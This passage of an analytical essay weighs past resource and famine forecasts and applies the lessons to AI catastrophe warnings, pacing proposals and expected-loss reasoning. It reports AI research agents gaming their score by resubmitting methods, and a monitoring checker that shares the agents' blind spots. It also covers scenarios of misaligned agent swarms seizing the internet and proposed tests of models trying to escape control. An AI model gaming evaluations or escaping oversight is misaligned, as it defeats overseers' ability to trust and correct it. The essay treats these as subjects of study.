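| Does it survive the shock? | Yes; the shock pays for it | Mostly; food aid covered the bad harvests | No; the stock barely recovered in thirty years |

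The last question matters most for sudden disasters. An oil shock does damage, but engineers survive it and their work becomes more profitable. People can't adapt by learning from repeated failures if the first failure leaves no chance to try again.

### What could adapt to dangerous AI

Safety research, defensive tools and institutions could all adapt to more dangerous AI. The best evidence that safety research can move fast is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked on ten known failures of small AI models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

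Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap to perfect behavior the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it made no progress on one of the tests.

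On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed them on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

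Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests they didn't need the help on problems of this kind. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

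Every failure in the experiment already had good tests, and much of the progress depended on them. When the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Agents would have no score to optimize for a failure nobody has learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated researchers could then produce a convincing safety case with systematic errors that neither they nor the humans notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. Everyone would then be confident in an unsafe model, much as trawler catches gave false confidence in the cod stock.

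Institutions can adapt even if alignment research falls short. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk try to control which capabilities companies develop and release, and argued that society also has to prepare for the capabilities that arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they expect very capable models to be widely available, treat alignment as only one defense among many, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience might mean repairing software before attackers find the flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and keeping manual controls in power stations.

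### When invention also produces the hazard

A new copper process makes copper less scarce without increasing the demand that caused the scarcity. AI research is closer to the cod trawlers than to the copper plants, because the work that produces better defenses also produces more capable systems to defend against. Jevons's point about engines may apply too, since customers will give a company's AI agents more to do as the company makes them more reliable.

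The hazard is also growing faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

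According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent AI research from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Faster research doesn't mean that today's models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

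How far the acceleration can go also depends on an elasticity of substitution, here between research labor and computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra takes two to three times as the plausible range. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, labor must increase by the square of that, four to nine times. She settles on roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report twelve.

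With a lower elasticity, these figures would be impossible. If σ were 0.5 and the weights equal, ten times the labor would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.8, and unlimited labor could do no more than double it. People who fear runaway AI progress thus share the cornucopians' assumption that one input easily replaces another, while skeptics who expect bottlenecks reason like the scarcity pessimists. A reader who thinks σ was generally high for metals and oil has some reason to take fast AI progress seriously, though computing power may be harder to replace than copper.

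In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra computing power is counted. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace then takes 3.5 times the labor if experimental computing power stays on its old path, but only twice the labor if computing power doubles as well. On his account, further acceleration therefore depends more on how many chips a company can buy.

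Safety depends partly on how fast safety research moves compared with capability research. Suppose that safety researchers have a 15% chance each year of finding a reliable method, and that dangerous systems are ten years away. The earlier formula gives a 78% chance of success in time. If capability research then doubles its pace and safety research doesn't, five years remain and the chance falls to 53%. If both double, it stays at 78%. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that safety research can keep up on failures that have good tests. Nobody has comparable evidence for other failures. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote on open-ended research tasks. If that weakness lasts, it will slow some capability research as well as the safety research that has no tests.

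### The pace of adoption, the money and the shock

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for having enough time rests on slow adoption. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, which gives hospitals good reason to be slow. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can put safeguards in place. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory that built it, where staff can use a new model the day it is ready.

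Payment is an even weaker point. Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. A company whose AI agent deletes a client's files loses the client, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. But no customer pays more for a model that is slightly less likely to cause human extinction, because the benefit goes to everyone, and insurers can't collect premiums for a loss that would leave no one to claim. As with climate change, the incentive has to come from liability, regulation or grants.

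Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI, although when the foundation first announced a commitment of that size, in October 2025, it also covered health research. Governments have so far been more reluctant to invest in resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses why and sets out proposals for resilience. Borlaug's sponsors were a foundation and a government, so this kind of funding can work, but they started two decades before the harvest that mattered.

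Whether an adaptation survives the shock depends on the kind of catastrophe. Vaccine factories, offline backups and manual controls would still be useful after an AI-assisted epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks, and people could learn from the first event before the next. They would help much less against an AI system that had taken control and was working to keep it. Defenses that rely on AI can also share flaws with the systems they check. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents and the program that checked their code for cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The checker caught real violations, but a blind spot in the model could affect it and the agents at the same time, just as a new disease could threaten a country's whole wheat crop if every farm planted the same variety.

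A cornucopian about AI could answer most of these objections with one demonstration. Outside testers would plant hidden faults in a model more capable than the systems checking it, including kinds of faults that no existing test covers, and count how many the defenses found. If the defenses found nearly all of them in one generation of models after another, the pessimists' argument about undetected errors would be much weaker. A falling share as models improved would mean that adaptation was not keeping up with capability, even if it had fixed many known failures.

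## Allowing for warnings that change the outcome

A warning sometimes leads people to prevent the harm it predicts, and it then looks wrong to anyone who checks only whether the harm occurred. Such a forecast is called self-defeating. A self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, comes true because people believe it. In December 1973, for example, the television host Johnny Carson joked about a shortage of toilet paper, and his viewers bought so much of it that many shops did run out.

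The trouble with the heeded-warning defense is that anyone can use it. A man who scatters powder to keep elephants out of his garden can truthfully report that he has never seen one there. Three questions help to separate good uses of the defense from bad ones:

1. Was the forecast conditional when the forecaster made it, so that it applied only if people failed to act?
2. Did people act after the warning, and because of it?
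3. Would the harm have followed if they had not acted?

A forecaster can claim that the warning prevented the harm only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If people acted for other reasons, a conditional forecast may still have been sound, but the forecaster can't take credit for preventing the harm.

### Crookes and the wheat famine of 1931

The chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the world was running out of land for wheat. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, he counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", growing by more than six million a year. He estimated that farmers could add at most about 100 million acres of wheat, which at the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre would feed the extra people only until 1931.

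The alternative was to grow more on each acre, which required nitrogen fertilizer. Trials at Rothamsted, an English research farm, had shown that about 23 pounds of sodium nitrate produced one extra bushel. Crookes wanted 7.3 extra bushels on each of the world's 163 million acres, so farmers would need about 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Chile, the main supplier, exported 1.2 million tons a year. By his more generous estimate, its deposits would last fifty years at a million tons a year but four at 12 million.

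His forecast was conditional. He asked what would happen "if" population kept growing at its present rate and farmers could not find enough land, and he promised that "the chemist will step in" before the famine by turning nitrogen from the air into fertilizer. A review of his book *The Wheat Problem* kept the condition when it restated the forecast. The Spectator was less careful, and compared the speech to Jevons's "sensational predictions" about coal.

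Chemists did step in. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) recounts how Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen between 1903 and 1909, and how Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch then scaled up the process at the German company BASF. Crookes probably sped this up a little, though it is hard to say how much was due to him. In *1900 On the brink of famine*, Hydro, a Norwegian company that began in 1905 as a maker of nitrogen fertilizer, credits his speech with fueling the concern about food. But chemists had known of the reaction for most of a century, Haber took up the problem after an inquiry from a Viennese firm, and Germany had a military reason to want its own supply, because ammonia is also a raw material for explosives.

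The famine would not have arrived in 1931 even without Haber. The world had so much wheat by then that prices collapsed, and in 1933 the main trading countries agreed to grow and export less of it. Most of the extra grain came from new land. Wheat fields on the Canadian prairies grew from 1.3 million acres in the late 1890s to about 25 million, though Crookes had thought hopes for the region exaggerated. The big exporters used very little synthetic fertilizer on wheat. Crookes had also forecast that the coming year's bread supply would fall a sixth short unless the next harvest could fill the gap early. The 1898 harvest was huge, years before any chemist could have helped.

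Crookes looks much better over a longer period. Johnson reports that between 30% and 50% of people now alive depend on synthetic nitrogen for their food. Crookes was right about which input would run short and how chemists would replace it. The defense that people heeded his warning is reasonable for the later twentieth century, but it doesn't justify the date he predicted.

### The ozone layer

The ozone warnings pass the test more clearly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction leaves it unchanged. If companies kept making CFCs, the ozone layer would thin and let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin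 cancer.

The US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979 and then 2% to 4% in 1984. By then, a skeptic could reasonably have thought that the problem was going away. But in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out the fastest reactions, which take place on ice particles in polar clouds.

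In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. Later amendments ended almost all of it. Apart from the warnings about the ozone layer, governments had little reason to give up a cheap and nontoxic product, though it helped that the manufacturers expected to sell the substitutes.

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty. With CFC production growing 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The 3% is a guess, and some users might have switched away from CFCs anyway. But the most common CFCs stay in the air for decades, so chlorine would have kept building up for a long time even if production had stayed constant. Scientists could also measure every step between the gas and the harm. They saw chlorine rise in the stratosphere while ozone fell, and after production stopped they saw the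 chlorine level off and the ozone decline end. Crookes had no comparable evidence for what would have happened without the response.

### Scoring a forecast after correcting its inputs

The Montreal Protocol also made a well-known climate forecast look worse. In 1988 James Hansen published three scenarios of global warming. Scenario B, which he called perhaps the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred, partly because it assumed more methane and CFC-like gases than the atmosphere ended up containing.

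A climate projection combines a guess about what people will emit with a theory of how the planet responds. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, evaluated the two separately. They found 14 projections in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added three from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For each, they compared the projected warming with measurements from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner.

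They made the comparison twice, first with warming per year and then with warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the extra heat, in watts per square meter, that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. The second measure is:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming a doubling would bring while the climate is still adjusting. A projection counted as consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

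On warming per year, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. Five projections became consistent, and one from 1970 no longer was. It had been right about temperature by luck, because its climate was too sensitive and this error canceled the error of leaving out every gas except carbon dioxide.

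Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than assuming no change scores 0. Roughly:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no change)

Scenario B overshot by 54%, so its score should be about 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, close to the published 0.48. Its forcing also grew 27% too fast. Correcting for that gives 1.54/1.27 = 1.21, an error of 21% and a score of 0.79.

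| Hansen's scenario | Growth of forcing | Skill, warming per year | Skill, corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Far too slow; roughly flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

All three scenarios come from the same model, so Scenario C's poor score comes from a defect in the method. The formula assumes that temperature keeps pace with forcing, which fails if forcing suddenly stops growing. The average skill score across the 17 projections was 0.69 on both measures, so correcting the inputs did not raise the modelers' average. One of the four authors works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but they published their code and data for anyone to check.

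This kind of correction is fair because the modelers published their assumed inputs in advance, other people measured the real ones, and the same formula applied to every projection, including those whose scores it lowered. Ehrlich's defenders can't correct his forecasts this way because *The Population Bomb* gave no formula linking food research or birth rates to famine deaths. The uncorrected score still matters, because most of the old projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, and a government deciding in 1990 how high to build a sea wall needed a good estimate of emissions as well as good physics.

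### Did *The Population Bomb* prevent a famine?

Ehrlich's forecast fails the first question because he said that nothing could prevent the rise in deaths. It also fails on timing, because plant breeders had started work on the new wheat 25 years before his book. Noahpinion points out that Norman Borlaug and his colleagues already knew, without Ehrlich's warning, that feeding a growing population would be hard. Their work may well have prevented much worse hunger in the 1970s, and the harvests would have been about the same if Ehrlich had never written the book.

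Worry about population had some effect. Noahpinion credits it with the voluntary family-planning program that Iran's religious leaders started around 1990, and argues that alarm about climate change drove the decades of research that made solar power cheap. But these effects came from widespread concern, and Ehrlich was one contributor to it. As a student, he had read a similar warning, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* (1948).

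### India's sterilization campaign

Acting on a wrong warning can do great harm. In June 1975, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay pushed a mass sterilization campaign. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that many states required sterilization for water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay raise. Teachers could expel children whose parents had not been sterilized.

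The magazine reports more than eight million sterilizations in 1975. The Shah Commission, which investigated the emergency, counted about 2.6 million in the year to March 1976 and 8.1 million in the following year, so the magazine seems to have assigned the later year's figure to 1975. The commission also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

Smithsonian Magazine understates Ehrlich's responsibility. It says that he wanted the United States to press other governments to launch vasectomy campaigns, but did not advocate the brutality. Yet in *The Population Bomb* he supported a proposal to sterilize every Indian man with three or more children, and wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause."

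But there is no good evidence that Gandhi's government acted because of Ehrlich's arguments. India had run a national family-planning program since 1952 and was already paying people to accept sterilization before his book appeared. The World Bank, the United Nations Population Fund and the International Planned Parenthood Federation promoted and funded population programs in poor countries, and the bank's president, Robert McNamara, praised India's campaign. Ehrlich probably made such programs more respectable among Western donors and voters. Anyone who denies him credit for the wheat gains because the research started earlier should use the same standard when blaming him for the sterilizations.

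The campaign seems to have achieved little even by its own goal of reducing births. Noahpinion finds no visible change in India's slow decline in births. Gandhi lost the 1977 election, and the number of sterilizations fell below a million the next year. In China too, the birth rate had fallen by more than half before the one-child policy began in 1980.

If Crookes had been completely wrong, the world would have wasted some chemists' time and still had cheap fertilizer. It also got cheap explosives, a harm he did not count. The Indian campaign did permanent harm to people who had not freely agreed to it, and would have done so even if the famines Ehrlich predicted had been coming. A record of a warning should therefore include the losses and harm the proposed response would cause if the warning is false, and who would bear them. Noahpinion suggests being suspicious of people whose warnings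 come with a ready-made solution. That is a decent rule of thumb, but it would have counted against Crookes, a chemist who said chemists would provide the solution.

### Proposals to slow AI down

AI companies have begun to respond to the warnings about their own products. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

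In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He still opposes a pause, but he wants a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

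Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Acting before an incident is sensible if the danger is real, but it also means skeptics have no near miss to examine.

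If governments adopt such measures and nothing terrible happens, both sides will claim to have been right. The more effective the measures are, the less we can learn from the absence of a catastrophe about which side was right. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by 2032 is 30% without pacing and 5% with it if AI is as dangerous as the pessimists think, and practically zero either way if the skeptics are right. A reader starts out giving each view a 50% chance. If there is no pacing and no catastrophe by 2032, the likelihood ratio is 70/100, and her belief in the pessimists' view falls to 41%. If there is pacing and no catastrophe, the ratio is 95/100, and her belief falls only to 49%.

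Some claims make it even harder to judge a warning that may have changed the outcome. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), state lawmakers call coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They give no date or probability. If the companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, the lawmakers can say that pacing worked.

### How much time the measures buy

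Researchers can estimate how much delay a given measure would cause, which limits how much anyone can excuse a missed forecast by saying that the warning changed the outcome. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest model of when superintelligence (ASI) will arrive.

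| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. He puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have so little effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but both rely on the same group's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing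 to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar view with simpler reasoning. If six more generations of models separate us from the dangerous ones, a 14-day wait for each adds at most 84 days.

These estimates allow the kind of correction Hausfather and colleagues made. Someone who forecasts a catastrophe by the end of 2030 can fairly move the deadline to early 2031 if every company adopts the 14-day wait, but not to 2035. But the estimates cover only the delay. The danger itself may also shrink if safety researchers use the time well, and nobody has a formula for estimating by how much.

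### Recht's objection

Ben Recht, who teaches a seminar on forecasting, thinks warnings about AI are closer to self-fulfilling. In *The Doom Franchise* (November 2026), he argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are built from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, which makes them "design documents, not forecasts". In his view, nobody should be impressed when some of the predictions come true, because AI companies are spending trillions of dollars to make that happen.

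He has a point about capabilities. If a company has announced that it will automate its own research, predicting that it will do so shows little insight into what happens next. But a prediction can be both a plan and a good forecast. Chip makers used Gordon Moore's 1965 projection of ever denser circuits as a schedule, and outsiders could still use it to anticipate what computers would be able to do. The right response is to treat the forecast as conditional on the spending, and to ask what its author expects if the funding stops.

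The argument is weaker for catastrophe. Recht says that technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, whether it kills people or keeps them as pets. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Even readers who doubt him can see that extinction isn't a product goal. If it happens, it will be because the engineers failed to control what they built, and we can't judge how likely that is from a list of their goals. Recht also groups AI forecasts with climate simulations as examples of "illusory objectivity", but climate models have a good record that anyone can check.

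Warnings can contribute to the danger in another way. Amodei says his concern about AI risk eventually led to the founding of Anthropic, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If AI does cause a catastrophe, some of the people who warned of it will have helped cause it.

### What to write down now

Both sides could make the coming years easier to interpret by filling in a few entries before any law passes. The probabilities here are invented.

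| Entry | A pessimist might write | A skeptic might write |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2032 without pacing | 30% | 1% |
| Chance with pacing | 10% | 1% |
| What counts as pacing | A 90-day wait at every leading company, with outside inspectors | The same |
| Longest extension of the deadline | Six months | The same |
| What isolated tests will show by 2029 | Models trained without the newest safeguards often try to escape control | They rarely do, even without the safeguards |
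| Cost if the warning is false | Later cures and slower growth | The same, with a figure |

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would otherwise prevent 1% of those deaths, an unnecessary two-year delay would lead to 1.2 million more deaths.

The isolated tests are the closest equivalent to Newman's simulation of a world without the Montreal Protocol. Researchers could train some models without the latest safety methods, keep them off the internet, and see what they attempt. If those models behave as well as models trained with the safety methods, the safeguards were probably not what prevented a catastrophe. If they regularly try to escape and the others don't, skeptics should accept that the safeguards helped prevent one. Amodei's botnet warning can be tested the same way, because he forecast what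 a swarm *could* do. Evaluators could give a swarm of agents a sealed copy of a large network by September 2027, or a few weeks later to allow for the 14-day wait, and see whether it can do what he forecast.

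## Judging tail risk separately

A warning about the worst outcome differs from a forecast of the most likely one, and both sides of the resource debate confused the two. When Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb*, famine on the scale he described was possible. India had just had two years of severe drought and relied partly on American grain. But Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent the disaster. If he had put the chance at 10%, the absence of such a famine in the 1970s would hardly count against him, and governments would still have had good reason to pay for wheat breeding.

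Ehrlich made the same mistake a quarter of a century later. In 1994 he and his coauthors declared that a population of 5.5 billion had "clearly exceeded" what the Earth could sustain, and put the best number at 1.5 to 2 billion (Sabin, *Betting the Future of the Planet*, 2013). There are now 8.3 billion people, and on average they live longer than people did in 1994. Populations this large may still prove unsustainable, but nobody in 1994 knew enough to say that they clearly were.

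Simon's supporters treated a good trend as a guarantee. Meadows reported that after the bet on metals, some people said technology had triumphed over geology, "as it always will". She was paraphrasing her opponents, but Simon's own claims were about as strong. According to Sabin, Simon claimed in his more exuberant moments that people would learn to make copper from other metals and to feed a population that kept growing for thousands of years. Ten years of falling metal prices can't support such claims, because a world heading for a disaster in 2040 could have had exactly the same metal prices in 1990.

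### The man passing the tenth floor

Ehrlich made this point by joking that Simon was like a man falling past the tenth floor of the Empire State Building. The man feels fine at that height whether a net or a sidewalk is below him, so his report that things are going well has a likelihood ratio of 1. But a man riding down in the elevator would give the same report. Ehrlich assumed that Simon had jumped, which is what the two men disagreed about.

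The comparison is fair if the person making it has separate evidence that disaster is approaching, and if their forecast allowed for little harm so far. The ozone warnings of 1974 met both conditions. Chemists could show in the laboratory how chlorine destroys ozone, and they expected the damage to build up over decades. Ehrlich's worry about the planet's capacity to absorb human impacts partly meets them too, since carbon dioxide was measurably rising. His forecasts about metals and famine don't, because he had predicted early harm, with higher metal prices by 1990 and hundreds of millions of deaths from famine by 1980.

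AI researchers who expect a dangerous system to behave well until it can take control can fairly use Ehrlich's reply if they predicted the good behavior in advance. They still need evidence, other than the good behavior itself, that such a system is likely.

### What quiet years show

The amount that a quiet period should change a reader's mind depends on how much risk the forecaster assigned to it. Suppose somebody gives a probability *p* to a catastrophe within *T* years, and the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through the first *t* years is then:

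P(quiet for t years) = (1 − p)^(t/T)

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, so the chance of three quiet years is 0.9^0.3, or 0.97. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero is nearly certain of those quiet years, so they multiply the odds of the 10% view against the near-zero view by only 0.97. A single quiet year lowers the odds more for a claim of 20% within one year, like Shlegeris's, multiplying them by 0.80/0.99, or 0.81, against a rival view of 1%.

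| Claim | Rival view | Quiet period | Odds multiplied by | Belief of a reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | Near zero | 3 years | 0.97 | 49% |
| 10% in ten years | Near zero | 10 years | 0.90 | 47% |
| 20% in one year | 1% | 1 year | 0.81 | 45% |
| 99% in ten years | Near zero | 3 years | 0.25 | 20% |
| 99% in ten years | Near zero | 10 years | 0.01 | 1% |

Ehrlich's famine forecast belongs in the last row, which is why one decade was enough to refute it. A claim that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within a decade can't lose more than a tenth of its odds if the decade passes without one. If people renewed the claim each time, it would take 22 such decades to cut its odds tenfold. Because this slow refutation protects bad tail forecasts as well as good ones, anyone who makes such a modest claim should have to offer some evidence besides the passage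 of time.

### When the risk rises each year

Most people who fear AI expect the risk to grow as the systems become more capable, rather than stay constant. The next table shows three ways to spread the same 10% over ten years.

| Yearly risk | First year | Tenth year | Odds after three quiet years, against near zero | Risk left in the other seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 1.05% | × 0.97 | 7.1% |
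| Doubles each year | 0.01% | 5.1% | × 0.999 | 9.9% |
| Halves each year | 5.1% | 0.01% | × 0.91 | 1.3% |

If the risk doubles each year, we learn almost nothing from three years without a catastrophe, and nearly all of the danger still lies ahead. If it halves each year, because the first systems of a new kind are the most dangerous, the same three years are mildly reassuring and most of the danger has passed.

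Deaths from today's AI are a poor guide for the same reason. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, while people are worried about later technology. A forecaster can abuse this argument by moving the danger to next year every time a year passes quietly. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down at the start how they expect the risk to be spread over the years. Someone who puts most of the 10% in the last three years has also set a date after which they can't postpone the danger again.

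Results on smaller disasters can help correct forecasts of larger ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody can check forecasts of the largest losses in time for the check to be useful, but the project will soon have results on the smaller ones. If accidents that kill a thousand people turn out to be much more common than forecast, the forecasts for larger accidents should go up too. This method works less well for a deliberate takeover, which might happen without any smaller versions first.

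### Nobody records an extinction

People can only ever read a history in which their civilization survived, however high the risk of extinction was. Suppose a thousand planets have civilizations, each with a 10% chance of destroying itself in any century. After five centuries, about 590 are left. Their historians can all report that their civilization has never been destroyed, and some will conclude that the danger was exaggerated, but the other 410 planets have no historians to record what happened. For the same reason, any list of past extinction forecasts will contain only forecasts that failed and forecasts that are still open.

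Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. John Leslie's example is a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. He could not have observed any other result, yet he would be sensible to suspect that they meant to miss. By that reasoning, people alive in 2036 can count ten quiet years as mild evidence of safety, as in the table of quiet years. If Leslie is wrong, the factor for any extinction claim is 1. That makes little difference to a 10% claim, whose factor would otherwise be 0.90, but a large difference to a 99% claim, whose factor would otherwise be 0.01.

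The problem is most serious for extinction. People could survive a permanent loss of control over AI and know it had happened, so the fact that this has not happened so far is ordinary evidence, though weak for the reasons already given.

### The expected-loss argument

A small probability can justify a large effort if the loss is big enough. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk which a policy removes, and *L* the number of people who would die. Then:

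expected deaths avoided = p × r × L

Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. The next table assumes a policy that removes a tenth of the risk. Its middle rows use median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 from a 2022 forecasting tournament. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports these figures.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths avoided |
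|---|---|
| 10% | 83 million |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 25 million |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 3.2 million |
| 0.01% | 83,000 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

These benefits have to be weighed against the deaths that AI would have prevented during the delay. A two-year delay would lead to 1.2 million such deaths if AI would otherwise prevent 1% of the world's deaths. The delay then breaks even at a probability of 1.2 million/(0.1 × 8.3 billion), or 0.14%. Both medians are above that, so on these assumptions the AI experts and the superforecasters should both accept the delay. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the delay would lead to 12 million deaths and break even at 1.4%, and only the experts should accept it.

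The weakest number here is *r*, which is invented and could even be negative, since a pause in one country might let a more careless developer elsewhere take the lead. People who argue only about the probability of catastrophe can miss that they disagree more about whether the policy would help.

False alarms also do harm. Sabin blames exaggerated fears of scarcity for price controls and for national investment plans that assumed high resource prices. American solar companies made ambitious plans because they expected fossil fuels and solar-grade silicon to become expensive. Several went bankrupt, although Chinese subsidies to their competitors also contributed.

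### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Multiplying a probability by a loss works only if the total is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the total might be infinite for some catastrophes, using global warming as his example. He called this result the dismal theorem.

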